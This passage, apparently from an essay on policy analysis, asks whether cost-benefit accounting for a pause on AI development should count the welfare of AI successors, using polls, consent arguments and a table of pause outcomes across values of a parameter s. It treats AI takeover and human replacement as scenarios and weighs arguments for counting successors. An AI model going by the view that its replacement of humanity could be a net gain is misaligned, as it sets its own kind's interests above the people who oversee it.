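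Surveys about extinction are harder to interpret. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* reports that 41 percent of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth, while 45 percent are not. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely and someone who thinks it would not be very bad could both say they are unconcerned. The 45 percent therefore can't be counted as people who would accept replacement by AI, and most of them probably just don't expect it.

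Gallup found in 2025 that 59 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the need for humans to do important or creative tasks, and 64 percent planned to resist using it for as long as possible. The first figure reflects a prediction rather than approval, and the second suggests that many people do not welcome the change.

None of these results directly measures whether people find replacement acceptable. A useful survey question would describe AI successors who are conscious and live well, state separately whether humans survive, and ask whether the respondent would accept the outcome. Pollsters could then vary the successors' happiness to see whether the answers change. For now, the claim that most people reject successionism rests on indirect evidence and on observers such as Teslo, who writes that successionism does not seem popular even in San Francisco. The claim is very probably true,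 but the evidence does not support putting a percentage on it.

### Reasons to leave the premise out

If the public rejects replacement, a democratic government has a strong reason not to count it as a benefit. Officials may know more than voters about the side effects of a drug, but not about whether it would be good for humanity to end. A legislator who privately puts *s* at 1.2 therefore has no mandate to act on that estimate.

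Public opinion can also change quickly, which matters when a decision cannot be undone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44 percent among Democrats and risen to 56 percent among Republicans, although overall confidence had barely moved from 46 percent. If a government wrongly excludes AI successors and the pause later ends, future governments can correct the mistake, but they could not correct a decision that led to lasting AI control.

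Teslo finds it hard to see at what point most of humanity would consent to a handover, and a violent takeover would not involve consent at all. Governments do impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them, for example by allowing aircraft to fly over houses. Economists often defend such policies by arguing that the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. But AI successors could not compensate anyone before they existed, and they could not compensate people killed in a takeover.

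Supporters of acceleration can answer that patients have not consented to a pause either. An 80-year-old man who dies waiting for a cure bears a loss that others chose for him. This is a serious objection to a pause, but it is equally strong whether or not policy counts AI successors. The lack of consent is therefore a reason to compare carefully the risks that pausing and accelerating pose to living people, and a stronger reason not to claim that the happiness of their replacements makes up for their deaths.

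The last argument appeals to duties between generations. In 1790 Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. On this view, people alive today resemble trustees, who may not give an estate to a stranger just because the stranger would enjoy it more.

Duties to the dead are hard to rely on, because earlier generations also wanted us to preserve monarchies and religious persecution. Duties to the unborn face the earlier problem that people who never exist may not be wronged. The argument is stronger for children. About a quarter of people alive today are under 15. They cannot vote on a handover, they would live with it longer than anyone else, and they have full standing under every moral view discussed so far.

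### Reasons to let it in

Appeals to consensus like Trumbull's have an ugly history. In the 1850s, a legislature in the American South could have found general agreement among voters that the welfare of enslaved people should not count in assessing a railway, but only because the people who would have objected had no vote. Majorities have also confidently excluded women, foreigners and animals, so the fact that most people would leave AIs out is weak evidence that they are right to.

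This comparison is strongest for AIs that exist or soon will. If a company creates a billion conscious workers and makes them miserable, leaving them out of the assessment will look much like earlier exclusions. The comparison is a weaker argument for creating successors in the first place, because enslaved people suffered under the policies that ignored them, while an AI that nobody builds does not suffer. Past injustice is therefore a reason to count the welfare of AIs that will exist, but it does not show that a universe full of them would make up for the loss of humanity.

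Leaving successors out also implies a value for *s*. Analysts who include the human future but not an AI future have set *s* at 0. If they include neither, they leave out the far future, which gives about the same result as setting *s* at 1. Officials could make either choice without noticing, and Ana and Ben could each accuse them of assuming the other's answer. An analyst who uses 0 should have to defend that value.

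Excluding AI welfare can even hurt people who want a pause. A negative *s* strengthens the case for a pause, but a government that refused on principle to consider AI welfare would have to ignore this. Someone who wants to count AI suffering but not AI happiness can appeal to the procreation asymmetry, but should state that they are relying on it.

### Publishing results for several values

Analysts can put the effects on living people in the main account, as most citizens would expect, and report the long-term future separately for several values of *s*. They then don't have to choose one value on the public's behalf. The 2003 Circular already contains similar provisions, such as the separate report on effects abroad.

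The table does this for Ana's ten-year pause, which lowers the risk of takeover from 10 percent to 5. In the first column, the pause ends on time. In the second, it has a 2 percent chance of never ending, which would forfeit the future's value. Both columns use Barnett's assumptions that AI would prevent every death and that a takeover would kill everyone, and neither discounts the future.

| Account | Pause certain to end | 2 percent chance it never ends |
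|---|---|---|
| People alive now, at any *s* | 270 million lives lost | 410 million lives lost |
| Long-term future, *s* = −0.5 | +7.5 percent | +5.7 percent |
| Long-term future, *s* = 0 | +5 percent | +3.1 percent |
| Long-term future, *s* = 0.5 | +2.5 percent | +0.6 percent |
| Long-term future, *s* = 1 | About 0 | −2 percent |
| Long-term future, *s* = 1.5 | −2.5 percent | −4.6 percent |

*Percentages are shares of the value of a human-directed future.*

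The value assigned to AI successors does not affect the top row of the table. Evidence about medicine might, because if AI would prevent only half of all deaths, a pause that ended on time would save a net 70 million lives instead of losing 270 million. The long-term account does depend on the value of successors, and in the second column the result changes sign when *s* reaches about 0.6. Better enforcement of the end date would move that point closer to 1.

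The choice of rows could still mislead. Readers tend to treat the middle of a range as the most reasonable value, so an analyst could make successors look better by adding rows for 2 and 3. Publishing the point at which the conclusion changes avoids much of this problem. The 2003 Circular recommends this approach, which it calls threshold or break-even analysis, for important effects that agencies cannot quantify. An analyst can tell a minister that the pause is worthwhile for the long-term future "if *s* is below 0.6" without choosing a value for *s*.

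Analysts should also publish the discount rate, because it can matter more than *s*. At 3 percent a year, a ten-year delay loses about a quarter of the long-term future's value. At that rate, Ana's pause would fail on the long-term account in this simple model unless *s* were below about −3. Readers who saw only that result might mistake it for a judgement about AI successors, when nearly all of it came from the discount rate.

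Whittington and MacRae thought problems of standing could not always be resolved, but that analysts should treat them more explicitly. They suggested that experts and politicians might work on these problems together. For AI successors, analysts could calculate the accounts and elected representatives could decide how much weight each deserves. The representatives might also decide that replacing people without their consent can never count as a gain, however happy the successors are. That would cap *s* at 1 and remove the bottom row.
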